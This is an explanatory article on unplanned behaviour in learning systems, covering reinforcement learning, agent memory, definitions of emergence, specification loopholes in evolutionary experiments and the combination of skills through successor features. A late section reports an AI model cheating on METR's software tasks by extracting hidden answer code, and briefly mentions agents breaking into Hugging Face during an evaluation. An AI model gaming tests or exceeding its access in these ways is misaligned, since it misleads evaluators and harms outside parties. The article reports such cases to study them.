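# Unintended but useful behaviour in systems that learn from experience

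## Learning from experience and acting on tasks nobody specified

A *learning system* is a program whose behaviour changes in response to data or the outcomes of its own actions. Engineers choose what it trains on and how success is measured, but they do not write out the resulting behaviour. The system can therefore combine things it learned separately into behaviour that its designers never specified. This behaviour may be useless or dangerous, but it may also solve a problem that nobody had prepared the system for. Roboticists, machine-learning researchers and legal scholars have written about this useful kind of unplanned behaviour under names such as emergence, open-ended learning and creativity, and their definitions only partly agree.

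### The loop of action and reward

*Reinforcement learning* is training in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts the system to obtain more of a numerical reward. Researchers call the system an *agent* and everything outside its control the *environment*. For example, the agent could be a robot that delivers parcels and meals inside an office building.

At each moment the robot has an *observation*, such as a camera image and the angles of its joints. Its *policy*, the rule for choosing actions, is usually a neural network that turns the observation into motor commands. After acting, the robot receives a new observation and a number called the *reward*, which might be 1 when a parcel reaches the right desk and 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm then changes the policy so that actions that led to reward become more likely, and the cycle repeats. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*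 (2026), a robotics textbook, describes this cycle of observing, acting and receiving a reward as common to most reinforcement learning algorithms.

The robot earns nothing for opening a door, though it often cannot deliver without doing so. For this reason the algorithms work with the *return*, the total reward from a given moment onwards. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as

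$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps adds 0.86 to the return, and one that arrives after 17 steps adds 0.84, so the faster route scores slightly higher. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward would count, and opening the door would be worth nothing.

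A reward function scores results without specifying how to achieve them. In *supervised learning*, the training data pair each situation with the correct answer, but a robot learning to grip a handle from reward alone has to try actions, including some that have never worked before. Training then strengthens whichever actions succeed. The designers don't have to work out the method themselves, but it may surprise them, sometimes disagreeably, as when a system finds a *loophole*, a way to score well on the written objective without doing what they wanted.

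### Where experience accumulates

An agent can store what it learns from experience in three places: the network's weights, a memory that lasts for the current task, and text or code that it keeps outside the network.

The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine what a neural network computes. Ordinary training changes them, usually slowly, and so changes the policy itself. *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes the weights from the agent's internal state, which is its running summary of the current situation. The internal state changes at every step and typically resets at the end of an *episode*, one complete run of a task.

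That short-lived memory can hold a whole learning process as well as track where the robot is. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network, which carries its internal activations forward from step to step. They fed it the observations, actions, rewards and end-of-episode signals that a reinforcement learning algorithm would normally receive. A slow, general-purpose algorithm set the weights. The network then learned unseen tasks quickly through changes in its activations, which it kept between episodes of the same task. On small problems it performed nearly as well as human-designed algorithms with guarantees of optimality, and the method also worked on a navigation task with visual input.

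Researchers now call this *in-context reinforcement learning*. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents that solve new tasks without changing their weights, using only the record of their own actions and observations as extra input. The usual explanation is that the trained network carries out some reinforcement learning algorithm each time it processes its input, but this remains a hypothesis. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) applies the term to a model's response to a prompt only if the context contains evidence the model can use to improve its later decisions on the task. A delivery robot would meet this criterion if it pushed a door three times without success, then pulled it, and pulled similar doors for the rest of the trip.

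Text and code outside the network can last much longer. A language-model agent may save a lesson or a working program and retrieve it weeks later. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives a formal description of such agents in which the output depends on the weights and on whatever the agent retrieves from its store, and experience changes only the store. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) compares keeping knowledge in an external store with keeping it in the weights. People can inspect, correct or delete a single record in an external store, but as the store fills up, an old record can rank so low in search results that the agent no longer finds it and in effect forgets it. Knowledge in the weights needs no search and may carry over to situations unlike the one that produced it. However, it is hard to locate and remove, and further training can damage what the network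 knew before, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. The same paper counts four stores rather than the three described here, because it treats the text in a model's context and the network's internal activations as separate kinds of short-term memory.

### Frozen systems and systems that keep learning

Developers often stop training a system before they release it, so its weights stay as they were on the first day. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, write this as $\theta_t = \theta_0$, where $\theta$ is the weights. Such a system can still get better at its work because its notes and short-term memory can change. Xu and colleagues object to calling this improvement learning by the model. They compare the model to a person who writes a lesson in a diary and benefits only when they think to look it up. If the notes disappear, the model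 is exactly as competent as it was before it wrote them.

The dispute matters here because it bears on how well a system can combine what it knows. Xu and colleagues consider a domain with $k$ basic concepts and a rule for combining any two of them, which gives $N = k(k-1)/2$ possible pairs. A frozen model looks up solved pairs in its store and gets those right. On pairs missing from the store it reaches an accuracy of at most $\bar{\alpha}$. To reach an overall accuracy of $1-\delta$, the store must hold at least

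$$n \geq \frac{1-\delta-\bar{\alpha}}{1-\bar{\alpha}}\, N$$

solved pairs. With 20 concepts there are 190 pairs. If the model gets half of the unfamiliar pairs right and the target is 90 per cent, it needs 152 of them in the store. That requirement grows with the square of the number of concepts. A suitable learner that changes its weights needs a number of examples that depends on the complexity of the combining rule, which can grow much more slowly.

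The proof depends on the frozen model being bad at unfamiliar pairs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that changing the weights has no advantage when the model can work out the combining rule from a few examples in its context. They also concede that nobody has tested the claim on leading models with equal computing budgets, and the experiments they review have mixed results. In one, agents that stored their reflections in weights did better than agents that stored them externally, and the gap was wider on types of question left out of training. In another, training a model on a few examples and simply showing it the examples led to similar performance on unfamiliar material. So a frozen system may well produce new combinations, but experiments are needed to find out how often.

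Some researchers want to let an agent's weights change while it works. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) proposes an agent that writes selected experience into a small set of additional weights during a task, so that the experience still affects its decisions after the text describing it has left the context. Such designs are still uncommon in deployed agents. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments, wherever they store it.

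### Emergence and open-ended learning

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo (2015) defined emergence as "unpredictably useful behavior." He deliberately avoided "autonomy", the word other writers preferred, because it suggested to him that a robot decides to act, and he saw little to gain from pretending that the robots of the time had anything like intent. He took the idea of emergence from the writer Steven Johnson, for whom it means that simple low-level rules combine to produce something both complex and useful, as when ants that each follow a few rules accomplish an elaborate task together. One of Calo's examples is a program called the Creativity Machine. Gillette reportedly entered a set of parameters into it and got back a patentable improvement to a toothbrush.

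Calo's definition has the merit of putting usefulness at the centre, but it is too wide to define what learning systems do, because it includes systems that do not learn. His examples include ants, which need not learn their rules, and a satirical Twitter account that automatically put the names of Fox News presenters into film reviews, which a program can do by simple substitution. The definition also uses the word "unpredictably" without saying whose predictions count. Calo was concerned with liability, which depends heavily on what a defendant could have foreseen.

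Roboticists came to the subject from a practical problem. Manufacturers have sold millions of floor-cleaning robots, each carefully tuned for one well-defined job, and a significant number of buyers still give up on them because the robot's behaviour does not suit their home. Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues (2020), in *DREAM Architecture*, asked what a robot would need in order to cope with jobs and places that its makers had never considered. They called the missing ability *open-ended learning* and gave it two features:

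1. The system can learn a task even though its designer knew neither the task nor the domain, meaning the surroundings in which the task arises.
2. The system gathers experience over time and can transfer knowledge from one learning session to another.

The first feature is demanding because somebody has to decide, before reinforcement learning starts, which aspects of the world the agent will represent and which actions it can choose from. A designer who does not know the task cannot make those choices well. Doncieux and colleagues therefore describe a robot with three loops running at different speeds. In the fastest, the robot carries out a policy it already has. In a slower one, it learns new policies. In the slowest, which they call redescription, it builds new representations of situations and actions to use in learning. This differs from *lifelong learning* in its original form, which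 used a single set of situations and actions, fixed in advance, for every task. They also offer a looser definition, the "ability to continuously generate novel and adapted behaviors", where "adapted" means that the behaviour fulfils a goal.

Three years later, Doncieux and two of his co-authors joined a group that redefined open-ended learning. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) objected that earlier definitions relied on long lists of properties, which made it hard to see what was special about open-ended learning. They also criticised a definition Doncieux had published in 2018 because it required every task to come with an external reward function, and designers cannot supply one for a task they have not anticipated.

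Their own definition keeps a single property. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, the process will later produce something new to that observer. Such a process must produce infinitely many different things, because after each new item the definition still requires another. The items can be behaviours, goals, reward functions or entire tasks. An agent that never stops learning does not necessarily qualify, because it could keep switching among a few policies it already has.

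This definition gains precision by leaving out value. Sigaud and colleagues admit that a process that has an agent count to ever larger numbers would satisfy an undemanding observer, and they suggest asking for items that are "substantially new" or "interestingly new". Endless novelty is the wrong test for useful unplanned behaviour, because a robot that finds one good trick and never another has still done something its designers did not plan. The definition's lasting contribution is to include the observer. Novelty and surprise both depend on who is observing, which Calo's "unpredictably" leaves out.

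### Four parts of a definition

Suppose the hypothetical delivery robot has learned to open doors in one course of training and to carry trays in another. It then comes to a door with a strong spring, which keeps closing before the robot can get its cart through. The robot opens the door, lowers an empty tray to the floor, wedges it under the door, and fetches the cart.

This behaviour is *learned* because both skills came from training. If an engineer had programmed a routine for propping doors open, the robot would only have been following it. The behaviour is *combined* because opening the door does not keep it open, and the robot's practice with trays did not involve doors. It is *useful* because the meals arrive, but only as long as the people in the building agree. If the door is there to stop a fire from spreading, wedging it open is a hazard.

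Wedging the door open with a tray is also *unspecified*, because no objective, reward or example covered holding a door open. But the designers did reward deliveries, so the wedge is an unspecified means to an end that they specified. The case would be stronger if a removal firm asked the robot to keep the door open for an hour, which no one had trained it to do, and it used a tray. The task itself would then be new, as the definition by Doncieux and colleagues requires. Neither case implies that the designers were surprised, since one of them may have guessed long ago that the robot would eventually use a tray to hold a door open.

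Whether the robot does the same thing the next morning depends on whether and how the experience was stored. If an algorithm has adjusted the weights in favour of what worked, the trick may have become part of the policy. If the robot saved a note about trays and heavy doors, it can use the trick again whenever it retrieves the note. If the robot kept the experience in memory only for that delivery, it will have to work out the trick again.

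## When learned behaviour counts as unintended, and when as useful

Whether the designers of the delivery robot should call its use of a tray as a doorstop unintended depends on which of three things they mean:

- Behaviour is *unspecified* if the designers did not write it into an objective, a reward or a set of examples.
- Behaviour is *unforeseen* if they did not expect it before they observed it.
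- Behaviour is *unwanted* if they would rather the system did something else.

Experiments in *digital evolution* show that a behaviour can fit one of these senses without fitting another. In these experiments, a computer copies programs or simulated creatures with random changes, scores the copies, and gives the high scorers more offspring. The scoring rule, called the *fitness function*, serves the same purpose as reward in reinforcement learning. An evolving population is a learning system in the sense used so far, although its behaviour changes over generations rather than within a single agent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of surprising results from researchers in the field.

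In one of these experiments, Sara Mitri and colleagues rewarded robots for finding food and avoiding poison. Each robot had a blue light it could switch on. Under conditions that the researchers expected to favour altruism, robots evolved to light up after reaching the food, which showed the others where it was. The researchers had not rewarded signalling, so it was unspecified, but it was neither unforeseen nor unwanted. Under conditions that favoured competition, the researchers expected the robots to leave their lights off. Some lit up anyway, but then drove behind the food, where the others could not see them. This was unforeseen, but it is hard to call it wanted or unwanted, because the researchers wanted to find out what would evolve.

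In 1994, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could move across the ground on limbs or by slithering. At first he got tall, rigid ones that fell over. He had not specified, foreseen or wanted them. If he had repeated the experiment with the same fitness function, he would probably have got more of them, but he would have foreseen them.

### What people put into a machine

An old argument implies that machines cannot do anything their makers did not intend. Ada Lovelace gave an early version in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions" to originate anything, and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. As a series of premises, the argument runs:

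1. A computer does only what its program and its inputs determine.
2. People wrote the program and supplied the inputs.
3. People who write a program and supply its inputs know what will result.
4. Therefore a computer does only what people already knew it would do.

Alan Turing rejected the third premise in 1950. One version of Lovelace's objection was that a machine can never take anyone by surprise, and he answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly or not at all. He thought people who found this odd were assuming that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. More care would not prevent every surprise. As Lehman and colleagues point out, computer scientists have long known that for many programs nobody can predict the outcome without running them.

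Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine, but would still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

Ten years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener had a working example. In a lecture that became an article in the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common saying that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. His evidence was a program from IBM that learned to play checkers. A simple game-playing program of the kind he described gives each possible move a score such as

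$$V = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \cdots + w_n f_n$$

where each $f$ measures something about the resulting position, such as the value of the pieces or how freely they can move, and each $w$ is a weight that determines how much that feature counts. The program plays the move with the highest score. If the weights never change, an opponent can learn its habits and exploit them. A learning program stops playing from time to time, goes through its record of past games, and works out which weights would have fitted the won games best. It then plays on with the new weights. According to Wiener, programs of this kind clearly outplayed the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of training, although they remained clumsy in the endgame.

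The first premise holds for this program, but the second holds only in a loose sense. People chose the features and wrote the rule for adjusting the weights, but the weights came from the games. The programmer can answer that the weights follow from his rule and therefore count as something he put in. On that reading, the second premise is true of every learning system, and the third fails instead, because a programmer who had known which moves his program would make could have played them himself.

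Turing's objection to the third premise also applied to ordinary programs, but learning makes the premise harder to defend. By the time an ordinary program is finished, its programmer has at least read the rules that will produce its behaviour, but a learning system will form some of its rules later, depending on its experience.

Arthur Samuel wrote the checkers program, and *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) shows him playing against it on an IBM computer in 1959. He replied to Wiener in *Science* four months after Wiener's article appeared. In a passage reproduced in *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* (Today in Science History), he denied that a machine has a will and maintained that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions"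 that followed from them by rules the programmer had specified.

A machine can behave in ways that nobody intended even if it has no intentions of its own. Samuel may well have been right that his program had no will, and Calo later doubted that robots had intent, but both views are compatible with unintended behaviour. The phrase "subsidiary intentions" obscures this because it counts every consequence of a person's rules as intended. By that standard, no program could have a bug, and Sims intended his creatures to fall over.

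Wiener accepted that people may in principle be able to understand everything they build sooner or later, but he worried that they would understand it too late to intervene. Samuel never accepted this view. In draft comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later writing on automation "almost paranoid" and his fears "largely unjustified". He also complained of people who blamed the computer for human failings. That complaint has some force in cases like Sims's, where the fault lay in the scoring rule that a person had written.

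### A test based on surprise

If designers can fail to foresee what their own systems do, it would help to have a way of identifying such behaviour. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed one for researchers who, in their view, were using the word "emergence" far too freely. They modelled it on Turing's test for intelligence, which replaces a definition with a procedure. It has three conditions:

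1. *Design.* The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in one language, $L_1$.
2. *Observation.* An observer who knows the design completely describes what the running system does as a whole in another language, $L_2$.
3. *Surprise.* The two languages differ, and the causal link between what the designer programmed and what the observer sees is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

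The designer and the observer in this test can be the same person. One example is Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells. It paints each black cell it lands on white and turns left, and paints each white cell black and turns right. In a run of tens of thousands of moves, the ant begins to build a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends in one direction forever. An observer who knows both rules would still not expect the highway, so the ant passes the test.

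Luc Steels designed a wall-following robot with two behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, which together keep it at a steady distance from a wall. He called the result emergent because describing it requires a category, equal distance from the wall, that neither behaviour uses. Ronald and colleagues disagreed because an observer who knows both behaviours can easily work out what they will do together. In their view, then, a system can combine two behaviours into a third without surprising anyone.

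Several people have found it odd that a property of a system should depend on someone's reaction to it, and the test gives them good reason. In 1987 Craig Reynolds produced lifelike flocks of simulated birds from three steering rules: keep clear of your neighbours, match their heading, and stay near the middle of the group. Although the birds' behaviour has not changed, Ronald and colleagues say that it was a clear case of emergence at the time but may no longer pass the test, because computer graphics has made the technique familiar.

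The test's inventors offer a partial answer based on how quickly the surprise fades once the observer thinks about the design. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) argued that for neural networks and evolved robots it may not fade at all. An engineer can know every weight in a network that reads handwriting and still be unable to explain fully why it recognises a letter it has never seen. They called this "unsurprising surprise", because the engineer expects the network to work without being able to say how. In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, they imagined a face scanner that recognises 98.5 per cent of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3 per cent at city hall. The engineer finds that the lighting is to blame but cannot explain the failure in terms of neurons and weights, and can only retrain the network.

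This makes the test more stable, but it still depends on the observer. Ronald and Sipper accept that emergence subsides as engineers come to understand a method over the years. A second difficulty is that the handwriting network passes the test even though it does exactly the job its makers built it for, so behaviour can be emergent by this test without being unintended in any of the three senses.

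A better remedy is to separate two meanings of "surprise". A behaviour can be surprising because it has no explanation, or because it differed from what certain people expected beforehand. Later research may explain the behaviour, but it cannot change what those people expected. Ronald and colleagues suggest in passing that researchers could write down their expectations before an experiment. Anyone could then check whether a behaviour was unforeseen. Without such a record, people who know the outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about this tendency, which is called *hindsight bias*.

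Even a written record shows only what the people who wrote it expected. Move 37, a famous move by the program AlphaGo, surprised professional Go players, but their surprise did not establish that the program's developers were surprised. Lehman and colleagues report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what will evolve, although a new simulation can still surprise them. A behaviour is therefore "unforeseen" by particular people at a particular time, and the term is objective enough to use if those people are named.

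### Loopholes and solutions that exceeded expectations

An unforeseen behaviour is not necessarily useful, so the table sorts cases both by whether the designers expected the method and by whether the result served their purpose or only the objective they wrote down. All the experiments come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues.

| | The designers' purpose | Only the written objective |
|---|---|---|
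| Method expected | Signalling robots. Rewarded: finding food and avoiding poison. Evolved: lighting up at the food. | A loophole that the designers already know about, such as falling creatures in a repeat of Sims's experiment. |
| Method not expected | Trail follower. Rewarded: covering more of a trail without leaving it. Evolved: a step counter. | Sims's creatures. Rewarded: average speed over the ground. Evolved: tall bodies that fell over. |
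| | Signal selector. Rewarded: forwarding the correct input. Evolved: a correct program that looked too short to work. | Sorting program. Rewarded: passing tests for sorted output. Evolved: a program that always returned an empty list. |

Sims measured each creature's average speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Tall creatures started with a lot of potential energy and turned it into speed by toppling, and some creatures somersaulted to travel further. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

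The sorting program came from a test of GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

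In the trail experiment, Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved simple digital organisms that could sense food beneath them and turns in the trail, but not where the trail ended. At best, the researchers expected an organism to take one step past the end and incur a small penalty. In one run, an organism evolved that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end.

Babak Hodjat tested a computing platform on the multiplexer, a standard problem in which a system must pass on the correct one of several input signals. His system produced a solution that seemed to have too few rules to be correct. The team suspected a fault in the scoring, so they tested the solution on every possible case, and it was right every time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the platform evaluated them.

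### One search, two kinds of result

Loopholes and useful solutions arise from the same search procedure. Let $F(x)$ be the score that the written objective gives to behaviour $x$, and let $P(x)$ be how well that behaviour serves the designers' purpose. The search looks for an $x$ with a high $F(x)$. Such a behaviour is a solution if $P(x)$ is also high and a loophole if $P(x)$ is low. Only people know $P$, and it plays no part in choosing which creatures leave offspring.

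Loopholes probably turn up so often because, as Lehman and colleagues explain, exploiting a gap in the scoring is frequently simpler than doing what the researchers had in mind. Ease of discovery explains useful surprises as well, so the frequency of loopholes doesn't show that they are special. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots that drove towards a light, to see whether evolution would arrive at a well-known design in which each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, turning the robot towards the light. Many of the robots moved in circles instead, tightening or loosening their curves according to the light. Spinning is easy to find for much the same reason as falling over is. A very large share of the possible settings produce it, while the classic design needs a delicate balance that very few settings provide. Spinning was also better, since the spinning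 robots still worked at high motor speeds, coped with differences in hardware, and got stuck in corners less often.

Comparing Hodjat's multiplexer with a 1997 experiment by Robert Feldt shows the same thing. Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier, and rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. The software was applying so much force that the number became too large for the simulator to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator sometimes recorded no stress. Both teams were suspicious of results that looked too good, and both solutions depended on a detail of the software that nobody had considered. The researchers could tell the two cases apart only by checking each solution against what they wanted.

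The same behaviour can be a loophole for one purpose and a solution for another. Ecarlat and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to find many ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to be limited to clumsy pushing. But the search found movements that struck the box against the gripper at the right angle to force it open, which left the gripper holding the box. This defeated an experiment about what an arm can do without gripping, but it would be useful to someone whose robot had a broken gripper.

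Wiener argued that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

That advice assumes that people know what they want before they see the result, and often they don't. Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had thought to rule that out. Ronald and Sipper describe engineers as wanting machines for jobs that they cannot specify and will recognise only when they see them done. In such cases, part of $P$ becomes clear only after the search has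 produced something to judge. Designers can abuse this by deciding that a loophole was what they wanted all along. A fair judgement needs reasons that would have seemed sound before the result came in, as the objection to a lens 20 metres thick would have.

### How much a collection of anecdotes proves

The experiments above come from researchers who volunteered accounts of surprising results. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists in the field, received 90 submissions, and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection, with the researchers behind each selected story as co-authors. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing unusual happened, so we can't tell from the collection how often surprises occur or whether useful ones are rarer than loopholes. Lehman and colleagues believe that badly chosen fitness functions are probably the most common source of surprise, but they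 did not measure this.

Ordinary scientific papers have the opposite bias, because researchers by convention report the final experiment that worked and leave out earlier attempts that a loophole spoiled. Publishing accounts of those attempts corrects this omission but doesn't show how common they are. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers on how often they are surprised, though this would still rely on the researchers' own reports.

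Another bias is that some celebrated solutions may be loopholes that nobody has noticed. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and saw scores improve nearly tenfold, but only by watching them did he discover that they were not jumping. Each had a heavy head on a long thin pole. As it fell head first, its foot swung high into the air, and the scoring rule counted that height as a jump. A researcher who looked only at the scores would have recorded a success. Hodjat's multiplexer is stronger evidence of success because his team tested every case.

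A single well-documented exception is enough to refute the claim that a machine does only what its makers knew it would do, so selection bias in the reported cases hardly matters to that argument. It matters more to anyone deciding whether to rely on useful surprises, because they need to know how often surprises are useful, and the reported cases don't show this.

### When the classification changes the result

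Language models now raise the same problem for the people who measure them. In June 2026, the nonprofit research group METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time people would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

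On some tasks the model obtained a passing result by means that METR classified as cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on what to do with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
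|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; outside the range where the tasks are reliable |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its attempts are the same in each row. Counting cheating as success treats the written score as the purpose of the test. Counting it as failure is METR's standard practice, but this may understate the model's ability, since it might also have been able to complete the task honestly. Discarding those attempts leaves no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

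This case does not fit neatly into either row of the earlier table. METR has a standing rule for cheating, so it expects some, even if it cannot predict the particular trick. Sims's creatures had a score but no instructions, whereas a language model receives the task in words. When it uses a strategy that those words forbid, the behaviour is not simply the result of something the designers forgot to mention. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

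A test organiser can discount a forbidden short cut, but the short cut can still have effects outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation, and their behaviour was both resourceful and harmful.

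## How skills learned separately combine to fit a new task

Reinforcement learning researchers have worked out several ways for an agent to combine skills it learned for other purposes, in enough detail to follow by hand. The agent can re-evaluate its old policies when the reward changes, join parts of different recorded runs, or treat whole skills as single actions and use them in a new order.

These methods rely on estimates of *value*. The value of an action, written $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation, or *state*, $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$.

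### Reusing old policies when the reward changes

Suppose an agent has learned several policies, each for a different reward, and somebody then changes the reward again. The agent could start learning from scratch. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how it can get a good policy for the new reward out of the old ones instead. They write the reward at each step as a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable facts about the step:

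$$r = \phi \cdot w = \phi_1 w_1 + \phi_2 w_2 + \cdots$$

For an agent that collects coloured items, $\phi_1$ could be the number of red items it picks up in a step and $\phi_2$ the number of blue ones. The weights $w$ define the task. With $w = (1,0)$, only red items earn points, and with $w = (1,-1)$, each blue item subtracts a point.

For every policy, the agent also learns $\psi$, the total amount of each feature it can expect if it takes a given action and then follows that policy. These totals are the policy's *successor features*, and they discount later items just as the return discounts later rewards. Because the reward is a weighted sum at every step, the return is the same weighted sum of the totals:

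$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot w$$

The totals depend on what the policy does and not on what anyone pays for it. When the weights change, the agent can therefore work out how well each old policy would do on the new task by multiplying and adding, without any retraining. It then takes the action with the highest value under any of its old policies, a rule that Barreto and colleagues call *generalised policy improvement*:

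$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \, \max_i \, \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$$

For example, suppose an agent has already learned policy 1 for collecting red items and policy 2 for collecting blue ones. The agent stands where three paths begin, and in the new task each item of either colour is worth one point, so $w = (1,1)$.

| Path | Policy 1: red, blue | Policy 1: value | Policy 2: red, blue | Policy 2: value | Higher value |
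|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3, 0 | 3 | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Middle | 2, 2 | 4 | 1, 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Right | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 3 | 3 | 3 |

An agent following only policy 1 would go left, where it expects the most red items, and one following only policy 2 would go right for the blue ones. Each would collect three items. With the combined rule, the agent takes the middle path, which neither old policy would select. It can expect at least 4 points there, because it could follow policy 1 from then on. It may get more, since it applies the rule again at every step and can switch to policy 2 whenever that looks better.

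The same stored totals work for quite different tasks. If the items become hazards, so that $w = (-1,-1)$, each old policy would run into three of them. The rule steers the agent away from the middle. The agent goes left and continues with policy 2, or goes right and continues with policy 1, and either way it should hit at most one hazard.

Barreto and colleagues proved that, if the stored values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as the best of the old policies from every state. If the values are wrong by up to $\epsilon$, it can fall short of that by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Another theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible policy for the new task. The loss is at most

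$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\right)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature vector in any step and $w_j$ are the weights of the tasks the agent has already solved. An agent should therefore do well on a task whose weights are close to those of an old one. The bound is loose, however. Take $\gamma = 0.9$, exact values, and at most one item per step. The new weights $(1,1)$ lie at a distance of 1 from the old weights $(1,0)$, so the theorem allows a loss of 20, although no policy could earn more than 10 on this task. For the red and blue items, only the comparison with the old policies tells us anything.

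The method requires the environment to keep working as it did before, since a locked door on the middle path would make the stored totals wrong. The features must also be able to express the new task. If the new task rewards green items and no feature counts them, the agent has no record of how many each policy would collect. A designer can make any reward fit the equation by adding the reward itself as a feature, but that requires knowing the task in advance. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) later showed that guarantees are possible even when the features cannot express the new reward exactly. These guarantees help when the features nearly capture the task, but they can't supply the missing information about green items.

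An agent can also learn features itself instead of getting them from its designers. In one experiment by Barreto and colleagues, an agent crossed four rooms to reach a goal and picked up objects of three classes on the way. The value of each class changed every 20,000 steps, creating a sequence of 250 tasks. Successor features more than doubled the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies, which had about twice the return of *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm for learning values. Some versions of the agent learned their own features from the first 20 tasks, and these seemed to reach good performance sooner than a version with features that predicted the rewards perfectly.

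In another experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions and also got better at reaching the other 8. But the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already described every test task to the agent. The arm transferred its skill to tasks it had not practised, which is a weaker result than handling tasks nobody had thought of.

### Joining parts of different runs

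An agent may also have to learn from a fixed set of recordings. Suppose a robot went from A to B to C in one recording and from D to B to E in another, and only reaching E earns a reward. Neither recording shows how to get from A to E, but together they contain the route A-B-E. Building a path from parts of different runs is called *stitching*.

Value learning does this without any special machinery. For each recorded step, a simple version of the algorithm sets

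$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. If every value starts at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the algorithm works through the recorded steps twice from top to bottom, the values change as follows:

| Recorded step | Reward | Value after one pass | Value after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
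| B to C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D to B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B to E | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the second pass, the step from A to B gets 0.9 times the value of the best step out of B, even though that best step comes from the other recording. An agent that starts at A now goes to B, compares 0 for C with 1 for E, and goes to E.

Updating one estimate from the next in this way is called *temporal-difference learning*. The alternative, a *Monte Carlo* method, scores each step by the total reward that actually followed it. In the table, it would permanently give the step from A to B a value of 0, because the only run from A ended at C.

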